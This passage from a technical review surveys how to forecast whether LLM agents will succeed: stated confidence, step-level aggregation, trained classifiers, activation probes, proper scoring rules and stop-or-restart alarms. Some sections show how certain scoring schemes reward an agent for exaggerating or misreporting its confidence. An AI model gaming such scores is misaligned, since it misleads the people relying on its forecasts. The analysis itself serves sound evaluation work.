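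The length of the agent's output is another simple predictor. On recorded runs from ALFWorld, the text adventure TextWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop, a formula using only step number and output length reached AUROCs of 0.77, 0.85 and 0.86, compared with 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46 for the same model's stated confidence. The formula had an advantage because it was fitted to known outcomes, but it still matched or beat stated confidence on ALFWorld and TextWorld after Hathidara trained the model to forecast its own success.

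Outside classifiers provide some evidence about when differences between attempts become visible. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied 63,657 runs by Llama 3 models, each lasting at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger agent, it was still about 0.50 after 20 turns. Across 17 models on another benchmark, stronger agents' failures were generally harder to predict, possibly because weak agents make more obvious mistakes.

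### How much of the late signal concerns the attempt

The AUROCs for web research are pooled across questions. Li and colleagues ran each question eight times, so they could have computed within-question AUROCs, but they report only a partial control for difficulty, using GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp. They sorted the questions into three groups by how many of the eight runs succeeded and calculated an AUROC for each group.

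| Successful runs out of eight | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Questions within a group still differ in difficulty. In the hardest group, a score based only on which questions the agent never solved could reach an AUROC above 0.8, so the observed 0.74 doesn't show that confidence reflects how the attempt itself went. In the middle group, a score based only on each question's success rate could reach at most 0.625, when half of the questions have three successes and half have five. This limit is approximate because the comparison leaves out runs without a switch, but the observed 0.82 is so far above it that late confidence almost certainly distinguishes between attempts at the same question.

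Part of the 0.82 may still come from run length. None of the web research results includes a step-number baseline, and this omission is more serious because progress is measured as a fraction of the finished run. Suppose successful runs take 12 steps and failed ones take 40. At their halfway points, the successful runs are at step 6 and the failed ones at step 20, so the step number alone ranks them perfectly. Someone watching live couldn't use this, because they wouldn't know when a run was halfway.

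This effect can be large. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure monitor and tested it on partial runs. It reached an AUROC of 0.63 when they stopped each run at 25% of its final length, but 0.57 when they stopped every run at the same turn, with about the same amount of input. Final length alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.61.

In web research, the bias could make early confidence look more or less predictive than it is. If agents become less confident as they search, long failing runs will have lower confidence at the halfway point, which overstates how well early confidence predicts the outcome. The bias will have the opposite effect if agents become more confident. Measuring confidence at fixed step numbers would avoid the problem.

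Run length is a fair clue to the outcome once a run has ended, but it may account for part of the final AUROC of 0.85. An agent still searching at its 80th call will probably fail and has good reason to state low confidence, but counting calls is enough to identify such a run. Confidence would be more useful if it also separated right answers from wrong ones among the runs that ended with an answer, but the published figures don't isolate those runs.

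### Calibration at each step

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a step-number baseline, a curve fitted to known outcomes that converts the step number into a probability of success. They measured both ranking and calibration. Their calibration metric, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), is ordinary ECE applied to forecasts made at chosen points during the runs, each paired with its run's final outcome.

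The agent had up to 50 steps for each ALFWorld task and up to six for each HotpotQA question, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. At every step, the agent estimated its chance of overall success.

| Task and model | TC-ECE, confidence | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
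| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

On ALFWorld, stated confidence was clearly worse than the step number on both measures. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They also gave the HotpotQA questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026. Its confidence ranked runs significantly better than the step number did, which was useless there because most runs were about equally short. But its TC-ECE was 0.25, more than 0.2 worse than the baseline's.

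Llama's AUROC of 0.29 could mean that high confidence predicted failure, or it could result from confidence rising as runs went on. Llama's average forecast rose from about 62% in the first ten steps to at least 83% in the last ten. Since most late steps belong to failing runs, this rise would push the pooled AUROC below 0.5 even if the agent ranked runs correctly at every step. Comparing forecasts made at the same step would show which explanation is correct.

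Pooling can also hide errors in calibration. The table follows Qwen2.5-32B through its 300 HotpotQA runs.

| Step | Runs still going | Average confidence | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

Over all 954 forecasts, average confidence was 64% and the average success rate was 63%. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the last. Most runs that reached step 4 had failed to find the answer quickly, and the agent did not lower its confidence enough in these runs.

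Recalibrating all the forecasts with a single curve reduced the TC-ECE from 0.13 to 0.03, but the forecasts at step 6 were still 41 points too high. The curve adjusts a stated 60% by the same amount at every step, although 60% at step 2 and 60% at step 5 correspond to very different success rates. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap between confidence and success at each step.

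Forecasts late in the run were overconfident in all four experiments. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low on average in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. Llama's were too high throughout, by 30 points early and 83 points late. Gemini's were 25 points too high early and 61 points too high late, though the late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. The early error varied from model to model, so a user can't correct for it without data on the particular agent.

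### Scoring the whole stream of forecasts

When an agent estimates its chance of success at every step, common metrics can give a high score to a poor series of forecasts. For a single forecast, the Brier score penalizes errors that AUROC and ECE miss. But evaluators often reduce the series to one number, such as the last forecast or the average, and score only that. If they score only the last forecast, an agent can state 99% at every earlier step without penalty.

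Averaging the forecasts before scoring them can reward exaggeration. Suppose a run has a 50% chance of success at step 1, and step 2 reveals that the chance is either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. An honest agent states 50%, then 80% or 20%, and its average forecast gets a Brier score of 0.183, where lower is better. If it exaggerates the second forecast to 100% or 0%, the score improves to 0.163. Scoring each forecast separately and then averaging the scores removes this incentive. The honest agent then gets 0.205 and the exaggerating one 0.225.

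Raghu and colleagues generalise this approach in their Trajectory Proper Score:

$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(F_t, Y)$$

Here $F_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, $Y$ is the outcome and $w_t$ is a positive weight. $S$ is any strictly proper score, signed so that higher is better. If the weights are fixed in advance, an agent gets the best expected score only by stating its true chance of success at every step.

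The researchers tested the score on 201 customer-service runs by Gemma 4 31B, whose stated confidence was nearly always about 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibrating the forecasts changed the AUROC by only 0.01. With $S$ as the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, recalibration raised the score by 5.67, from 5.66 below that of a constant forecast at the base rate to 0.008 above it. The agent's confidence was therefore badly scaled and contained almost no information about the outcome. The size of the improvement depends partly on how the researchers capped extreme forecasts, because a failed run rated at exactly 100% would otherwise score negative infinity.

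In their experiments, Raghu and colleagues gave early steps more weight and rescaled the weights to add up to 1 in each run, which can reward an agent for misreporting its confidence. The first forecast has a weight of 0.4 in a four-step run and 0.2 in a nine-step run. If half of an agent's runs succeed in four steps and the other half fail in nine, the agent maximises its expected score by forecasting a 67% chance of success at the first step, although the true chance is 50%. Honest forecasts are guaranteed to maximise the expected score when all runs have the same length. The guarantee fails here because successful and failed runs differ in length, so the weight depends on the outcome. Weights that depend only on the step number would preserve the guarantee.

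Forecasts can score well at every step solely because they reflect which tasks are hard. An evaluation of forecasts made during a run therefore needs two tests. Scoring all the forecasts tests whether the probabilities are right, and a depth-matched comparison tests whether they contain information about the particular attempt.

The evaluation also has to include runs that hit the step limit. In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey report that scoring only completed WebShop runs would have excluded 47% of the usable runs, and that the excluded runs were about three times as long as the rest. They treat the outcomes of these runs as unknown, since the agent might have succeeded with more time. But a user with a fixed budget needs to know the chance of success within that budget, so a run that exhausts it without finishing the task counts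 as a failure.

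## Building better forecasts from step-level signals

Researchers can combine an agent's signals from each step into one forecast using simple arithmetic or classifiers that learn from past runs. They can also train the agent so that its stated confidence needs less correction.

### Four ways to combine step confidences

Suppose the agent repairing the calendar program takes five steps. It is 90% confident that it has opened the right file, 80% that it has found the cause of the crash, 60% that its edit is correct, 90% that its tests cover the problem, and 95% that the patch is ready to submit. The table shows the results of applying four rules to these five numbers, and the results if the agent took five more steps with the same confidences.

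| Rule | Forecast after five steps | Forecast after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 37% | 14% |
| Minimum | 60% | 60% |
| Mean | 83% | 83% |
| Last value | 95% | 95% |

The product of the step confidences is the correct probability of task success if one failed step ruins the run and each confidence is the probability that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. If the confidences don't account for earlier steps, dependence between steps makes the product wrong.

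Using the minimum assumes that a run is as reliable as its weakest step. If every step has to succeed, this is an upper limit on the run's reliability, and it is correct only if the weakest step fails whenever any other step does.

The mean of an agent's step-level confidence is the expected share of steps that succeed, not the chance that the run succeeds. One step with very low confidence barely changes the mean. If an agent is 90% confident in 49 steps and 10% confident in one, the mean is still 88%.

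If each step's confidence is already a sound forecast of whether the whole run will succeed, the last one is the best choice, because it can use all the information available to the earlier ones. Multiplying these forecasts would count the same risk repeatedly. If an agent correctly gives its run a 60% chance of success at each of five steps, the product is about 8%.

So the right rule depends on what the agent was asked and on whether later steps settled earlier doubts. If the tests checked the uncertain edit, the 60% is out of date and the 95% may be fair, but if they never set the date to 29 February, the edit is still in doubt.

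Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, compared three of these rules on 140 household tasks from ALFWorld and 140 shopping tasks from WebShop. They derived the product from the chain rule but didn't score it. Their study used models including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the results for an ordinary agent:

| Rule | AUROC, ALFWorld | ECE, ALFWorld | AUROC, WebShop | ECE, WebShop |
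|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.913 | 0.306 | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| Mean | 0.783 | 0.286 | 0.758 | 0.342 |
| Minimum | 0.667 | 0.255 | 0.608 | 0.329 |

Ranking runs by their last confidence value worked best by a wide margin, but much of that advantage comes from measuring confidence when the run is already ending. In a successful ALFWorld run, the last confidence value accompanies the action that completes the task, while many failed runs end because they reach the 50-step limit.

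The minimum had the lowest ECE, probably because the agent was overconfident and the minimum is never higher than the other two. None of the rules gave good probabilities. Their Brier scores were between 0.24 and 0.31, which is worse than constant forecasts at the agent's success rates would have scored: 0.23 on the household tasks (63.6% success) and 0.21 on the shopping tasks (29.3% success).

Zhang and colleagues also had the agent keep each confidence score and a written reason for it in its context, so that it could read them at later steps. This raised the AUROC of the minimum confidence to 0.807 on ALFWorld and 0.725 on WebShop, and cut its ECE to 0.104 and 0.138, respectively. The agent completed only three more tasks on each benchmark, so the change improved the forecasts much more than the agent's task success.

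### Giving some steps more weight

Not every doubtful step matters equally. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, an early method for agents, multiply each step's uncertainty $U_i$ by a weight $W_i$ and combine the results over $N$ steps:

$$U_{\text{agent}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

The uncertainty comes from the token probabilities of the agent's reasoning and action. Squaring makes large values count for more. With four equal weights and uncertainties of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the formula gives 2.6, whereas the mean is 2.

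The weight is meant to be high when the agent is off track. A small language model measures how much the run so far has drifted from the question and how poorly the latest observation matches the agent's action. A hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a sequence of measurements, then estimates whether the run is on track, somewhat off or far off. It learns from examples that people have labelled.

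The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on three sets of questions with access to search. Averaging the published results over the nine combinations shows which parts of the method helped:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Final step only | 0.63 |
| Mean of all steps | 0.65 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.67 |
| More weight on later steps | 0.69 |
| Weights from the two distances | 0.73 |
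| Weights from the hidden Markov model | 0.74 |

The distances account for most of the gain, and the hidden Markov model adds little given the labelling it requires. The gain also depends on the task. The full method raised AUROC over equal weights by an average of 0.15 on StrategyQA, but by only 0.03 on the other two sets. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

The final step's token probabilities gave the worst forecast here, although the last stated confidence gave the best one in the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments. Both the tasks and the signals differed. A stated confidence can reflect the whole run, while the token probabilities of one step mostly reflect the model's certainty about what to write next.

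### Uncertainty inherited from earlier choices

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty about an action into a part that belongs to the current step and a part inherited from earlier steps. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H$, which is zero if only one action is possible and grows as more actions become about equally likely. For the first two actions, $y_1$ and $y_2$,

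$$H(y_2) = H(y_2 \mid y_1) + I(y_1; y_2)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the second action once the first action is known. The second term, called mutual information, is how much the first action reveals about the second.

Suppose the coding agent is equally likely to blame the crash on the date library or on the display code, and then always opens the matching file. At step 2 it looks completely certain, because its diagnosis at step 1 leaves only one possible action. The first term is therefore zero, and step 2 inherits all of its uncertainty, one bit, from step 1.

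UProp estimates the uncertainty a step inherits from earlier steps by measuring how much the possible actions at those steps differ in wording. Calculating it exactly would require following every branch the run could take, so UProp runs the agent ten times and draws ten possible actions at every step. This takes about a hundred times as many model outputs as one run.

This shortcut leaves out the later action. If the agent wavers between two differently worded searches that return the same page, its choice doesn't affect the next step, so the true inherited uncertainty is zero, but UProp's estimate would still be high.

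The gains were modest. Across five models, including GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V3, the method's AUROC averaged 0.771 on operating-system tasks, compared with 0.748 for a plain average of the steps' own entropy. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Duan and colleagues report that removing the inherited part lowered AUROC on the operating-system tasks by about five points, but the reduced method scored below the plain average, so the full method's 2.3-point gain over that average is a better measure of what it adds.

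### A classifier that reads the whole run

Rather than choose a rule in advance, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, let a classifier learn one from past runs. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), summarises the token probabilities of a finished run in 48 numbers, or features. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, how it looks at the first and last steps, and how many steps and tokens the run contains. A logistic model converts the features $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability of success:

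$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

The classifier learns a vector $\mathbf{w}$ with one weight per feature, and a constant $b$ that shifts all the forecasts up or down. A reduced version sets many of the weights to zero. A simple model like this suits the small amount of data available. With 100 to 400 training runs, its errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks and other more flexible classifiers.

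The researchers tested HTC on eight benchmarks, with models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table compares the reduced version with stated confidence and with the last step's token probabilities after temperature scaling, a standard correction. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and GPQA graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark and measure | Stated confidence | Last step, corrected | HTC |
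|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, AUROC | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SimpleQA, ECE | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPQA, AUROC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| GPQA, ECE | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, ECE | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC greatly reduced the ECE but hardly improved the ranking, so it mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeds there. The comparison with temperature scaling also favours HTC. An overconfident agent's forecasts on very hard questions need to move from above 50% to below it. Temperature scaling can't do this because it only pulls forecasts towards 50%, but HTC can with its constant $b$. Platt scaling also has a constant, so it would have been a fairer baseline.

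The most useful features varied between tasks. On GPQA, they came mainly from the first and last steps. On SimpleQA, changes between steps and fluctuations within them were also useful.

### Does a trained classifier transfer to new tasks?

Zhang and colleagues then applied classifiers to benchmarks that weren't in their training data. These are the results for the reduced version. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

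| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on target | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the classifier trained on MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that benchmark, but its probabilities were about 50 points off. A user in this case might need only enough local results to re-estimate $b$. That wouldn't be enough for the move from SimpleQA to GPQA, where the ranking also got worse.

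The researchers trained a general classifier on seven benchmarks together and tested it on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks. It was better calibrated than a classifier trained on GAIA itself (ECE of 0.118 compared with 0.142) but worse at separating successes from failures (AUROC of 0.647 compared with 0.686). The general classifier's Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% gets whatever the base rate, so its forecasts contained little information about individual runs.

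### Probes of internal activations

Token probabilities reflect only the end of a model's computation. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tests two ways of forecasting success from the model's internal activations, a list of several thousand numbers that each layer reads and updates.

Their action probe uses the last layer's activations at the end of each action, before the agent sees the result. The probe averages these activations over the run, leaving out the final "submit" command, which could reveal how the run ended. Principal component analysis compresses the average to 64 numbers, and a logistic model converts those into a probability. The researchers fitted every stage on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the held-out fifth until every run had a forecast.

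The other method measures how the activations move rather than what they contain. Its 28 features include the angle between activations at successive points of the run and whether the overall path is direct or winding.

The tasks involved Bash commands, SQL database queries and short Python functions. The table gives AUROCs, with HTC and a simple average of token probabilities as baselines.

| Task and model | Token average | HTC | Movement | Action probe |
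|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Bash, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Bash, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| SQL, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
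| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Python, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The action probe ranked runs best in eight of the nine cases and beat HTC by an average of 0.06, while the movement features did no better than HTC on average. The useful information therefore seems to be in the content of the activations, and it may largely be information about the task itself. Activations at an action also reflect the request the agent is working on, so the probe could learn that certain kinds of database query usually fail.

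The experiment can't rule this out because each model attempted each task once, always choosing the most likely token, so there were no successful and failed runs of the same task to compare. A probe of the task description alone would show how much of the AUROC comes from difficulty. SAUP and UProp also scored one answer per question, so the same doubt applies to their results.

The weakest baseline often had the best calibration. For DeepSeek on Python, the token average had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52. After being fitted to past results, it predicted the base rate for almost every run.

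These models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and no run lasted more than ten turns. Mammen and colleagues estimate that the action probe would add less than 0.05 milliseconds per action in live use, which would make it practical as an early warning. But the scores in the table use activations from the whole run, so they don't show how well the probe works partway through a run. *Doomed from the Start* did find early signs of failure with probes, also on small models.

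### Training an agent to state better odds

All these methods correct an agent's signals from outside. Hathidara instead trained Qwen2.5-7B to state better probabilities. In the live version of the training, the agent attempted each task six times and stated at every step its chance of completing the task. Once an attempt had ended, each of its steps earned a reward based on the stated chance $c$ and the outcome $Y$:

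$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

This is one minus the Brier score of the forecast. If the true chance of success at that step is $p$, the expected reward is therefore

$$1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

The agent controls only the last term, which lowers its average score unless $c = p$. If the true chance is 20%, it scores an average of 0.84 by stating 20%, 0.80 by stating zero and 0.35 by stating 90%.

A reward that falls in proportion to the error, $1-|c-Y|$, does not have this property. With the same 20% chance, the agent would earn 0.80 on average by stating zero and only 0.68 by stating 20%. In training on recorded WebShop runs, this reward nevertheless produced an AUROC of 0.84, close to the 0.86 from the squared reward. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't detect such exaggeration.

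Hathidara tested four variants of the squared reward in live training on ALFWorld, each with an extra term to stop the stated chances from bunching together. In one variant, this term was $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, which rewards answers near 50%. The best answer then shifts from the true chance $p$ to $(p+0.2)/1.4$, so an agent with a true chance of 6% does best by stating about 19%.

Training lowered the ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs lasted longer. Training brought the agent's average confidence closer to that rate, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents.

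The variant whose reward included a term pulling forecasts towards 50% had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.115. At this base rate, an agent that had learned this reward perfectly would overstate its chances of success by about 13 percentage points on average, so the term may explain most of the remaining error.

Ranking also improved. Over the first three steps, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. In a separate check before training, the agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first forecasts separated easier tasks from harder ones.

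On ALFWorld, this gain came from recognising hard tasks, and the agent got no better at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. None of the four variants significantly changed the within-task AUROC over the first three steps. But the test was weak because only 7 to 13 tasks per variant had both successful and failed attempts before and after training.

On TextWorld, training did improve within-task comparisons early in the run. The AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole run. All attempts at a task begin from the same text, so at the first step they differ only in the action the agent has chosen. The agent may have learned to recognise a poor opening move.

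In the experiments with recorded runs, the training also led the model to assign such high probabilities to its tokens that token entropy stopped predicting success. Entropy's AUROC ended up at 0.40 on TextWorld and 0.43 on WebShop, worse than chance. A classifier like HTC, which relies on token probabilities, might need retraining after the agent has learned to state more accurate odds.

### Forecasts without self-assessment

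A forecaster can also ignore everything the agent reports. *Agent psychometrics*, from April 2026, adapts item response theory, a method for analysing exams. It gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\beta$, and forecasts

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

An agent whose ability exceeds a task's difficulty by one unit has a 73% chance of success. Ability is the sum of one number for the language model and another for its scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and instructions. For a task that no agent has attempted, another language model rates features such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires, and a regression converts the ratings into a difficulty score.

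The table shows AUROCs for new tasks on four coding benchmarks. GSO tests whether agents can make programs run faster.

| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Agent and task description | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus code, tests and reference solution | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
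| Difficulty measured from agents' actual results | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Someone about to start an agent on a new task has no reference solution, so the second row is closer to what they could achieve. These figures can't be compared directly with the self-assessment figures. The figures here pool runs by many agents, so knowing which agents are strong is enough for an AUROC of around 0.7. Within a single agent's runs, the forecast in the first row is constant, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

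The method works much better when other agents have already attempted the task. For new combinations of a known model with a known scaffold, the AUROC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On a new benchmark, it was about 0.7.

An outside forecast of this kind is the same for every run of one agent on one task, so it can't identify which runs will fail. A step-level signal could add that information. Suppose the outside forecast is 30%, and the agent then shows a sign that is twice as common in successful attempts at the same task as in failed ones. The odds of success double, and the forecast rises to 46%. If the sign is more common in successful runs only because those runs tend to involve easier tasks, the forecast should stay at 30%, because it already accounts for the task's difficulty and doubling the odds would count it twice.

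The main results for SAUP, UProp, HTC and the activation probes compare them with other measures of confidence, so they don't show how much these methods would add to a good estimate of difficulty. Shi and Assunção's classifiers added nothing measurable to such an estimate.

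## Using a forecast to stop, retry or ask for help

Someone who can see a forecast during a run has to decide whether to let the agent continue, stop it, start again or hand the task to someone else. The simplest case is a choice between continuing and stopping. Let $q$ be the chance that the run will succeed, $V$ the value of a success and $C$ the expected cost of finishing the run. If a failed run and a stopped run are both worth nothing, continuing is worth $qV-C$ on average and stopping is worth zero. The agent should therefore continue while

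$$qV > C$$

If a repaired calendar program is worth $10 and the rest of the run would cost $2, the agent should continue as long as its chance of success is above 20%. Money already spent doesn't matter, since stopping won't bring it back. The cut-off therefore falls as the run nears its end, reaching 5% when there are 50 cents left to spend.

If a failure does damage $D$, the condition becomes $qV-(1-q)D > C$. With $10 of damage in the same example, the cut-off rises from 20% to 60%. This version of the rule applied to the models in the work-contract experiment, which lost a dollar for each wrong solution.

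The simple rule slightly undervalues continuing, because the user can let the agent run for a few more steps and still stop it later. The full rule, given in *STARE* (2026) for agents that answer questions about long videos, is to stop at the first checkpoint where giving the current answer is at least as good as the best way of continuing.

### What a halfway alarm is worth

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of equal cost, and 30 of them would succeed. Halfway through, an alarm sounds in 40% of the failing runs and 25% of the successful ones. Stopping every run with an alarm would end 28 failing runs and lose seven or eight successful ones. It would save half the cost of about 35 runs, or roughly the cost of 18 full runs.

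Stopping runs because of this alarm is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about 2.4 runs. But at a 30% success rate, a success must be worth at least 3.3 runs to justify starting the agent. So if the runs were worth starting, this alarm is not a good reason to stop them.

The alarm is too weak to justify stopping a run halfway, because 21% of the runs it flags would still have succeeded. If a success is worth 3.3 runs, stopping with half the run left makes sense only when the chance of success is below 15%, and that cut-off is lower if a success is worth more. A halfway alarm therefore has to cut the chance of success to less than half its starting value. At a 30% success rate, it has to be at least 2.4 times as common in failing runs as in successful ones, and this one is only 1.6 times as common.

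A more selective alarm or an earlier one can pay. All the alarms in the table catch 40% of failures.

| Alarm | Successes kept | Cost, in full runs | Successes per 100 runs' cost | Pays if a success is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 30 | – |
| Halfway, stops 25% of successes | 22.5 | 82 | 27 | 2.4 runs |
| Halfway, stops 10% of successes | 27 | 84.5 | 32 | 5.2 runs |
| After a tenth of the run, stops 25% of successes | 22.5 | 68 | 33 | 4.3 runs |

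If a success is worth 20 times the cost of a run, stopping a run is a mistake even with the better alarms. The calculation also assumes that failing runs cost as much as successful ones, but failing runs often last longer, which makes stopping more attractive.

*StopLoss* (2026) evaluates alarms similarly, by the cost per remaining success, including monitoring. *Doomed from the Start* instead lets the user choose what share of successful runs must be left to finish, then sets the alarm at each early round to meet that target. With a target of 90%, its series of alarms saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single alarm.

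An agent can also predict its own failure. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped a run whenever the model predicted that it couldn't finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but also stopped the most runs that would have succeeded. If a success is worth the price of 20 runs to a user, losing 4.2 successes per 100 runs is equivalent to losing the price of 84 runs, so stopping would be a bad policy for that user.

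### Restarting after a low final confidence

In web research, an agent's confidence is a weak predictor of the outcome until the end of the run, which suggests waiting until then to act on it. *Last Step Matters* compares waiting with intervening during the run, using two models on the two BrowseComp sets and Humanity's Last Exam.

In the method from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, the agent paused during the run to reflect and make a new plan whenever its confidence fell below 80. It repeated this until its confidence recovered or it ran out of steps. The other method, BrowseConf, let the agent finish the run. If its final confidence was below 90, the agent started again from scratch, with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. It could make up to ten runs per question.

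The researchers counted the total steps used, including reflection steps and all the steps of repeated runs. At a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three benchmarks, and accuracy rose with each additional run allowed.

The quality of the alarm explains why restarting could work. The table gives averages over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark in the main study, where 62% of runs failed. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

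| Alarm | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 80 at halfway | 62% | about 48% |
| Confidence below 90 at halfway | 96% | about 88% |
| Confidence below 90 at the end | 76% | about 17% |

If every attempt had the same 38% chance of success, an agent that restarted until its final confidence reached 90 would end with the right answer 68% of the time and need about 2.2 runs per question. In practice, its accuracy would improve less and it would need more runs, because an agent that fails a hard question once will probably fail it again.

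The experiment compares two complete methods, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference. A restart also removes the failed attempt from the agent's context, while reflection leaves it there. The baseline was an agent without any intervention, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would help to run the agent several times and take the most common answer.

Restarting is easy in web research because searches leave nothing to undo. A coding agent changes files as it works, so somebody has to restore them before a new attempt. There is also less need to wait until the end of a coding task to decide whether to restart, since confidence was more informative halfway through command-line tasks.

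The value of another attempt is how much it improves on the best result so far. *GainCtrl* (2026) therefore predicts this improvement rather than failure, and stops when the predicted improvement is small. Across three environments and three agents, it generally used fewer tokens to reach the same quality of result. These figures don't include the resources needed to run and reset the environment.

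### An accurate alarm that lowered success

When an alarm triggers a correction, the outcome depends on how the agent responds. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure from an agent's steps, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per run.

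On HotpotQA, these corrections lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Qwen-3-8B lost 2 to 7 points, and GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4. Nearly all the losses came from corrections in the first two steps of runs that were already on course. After a correction, an agent often dropped a right answer and began an unnecessary search, which set off more alarms.

Better predictions wouldn't have helped much. Applying corrections only to runs that would otherwise have failed would have raised success by just 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points.

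Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade with three rates. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without corrections, $r$ the share of those failures that succeed with corrections, and $d$ the share of the original successes that fail with corrections. Then

$$\text{change in success rate} = pr-(1-p)d$$

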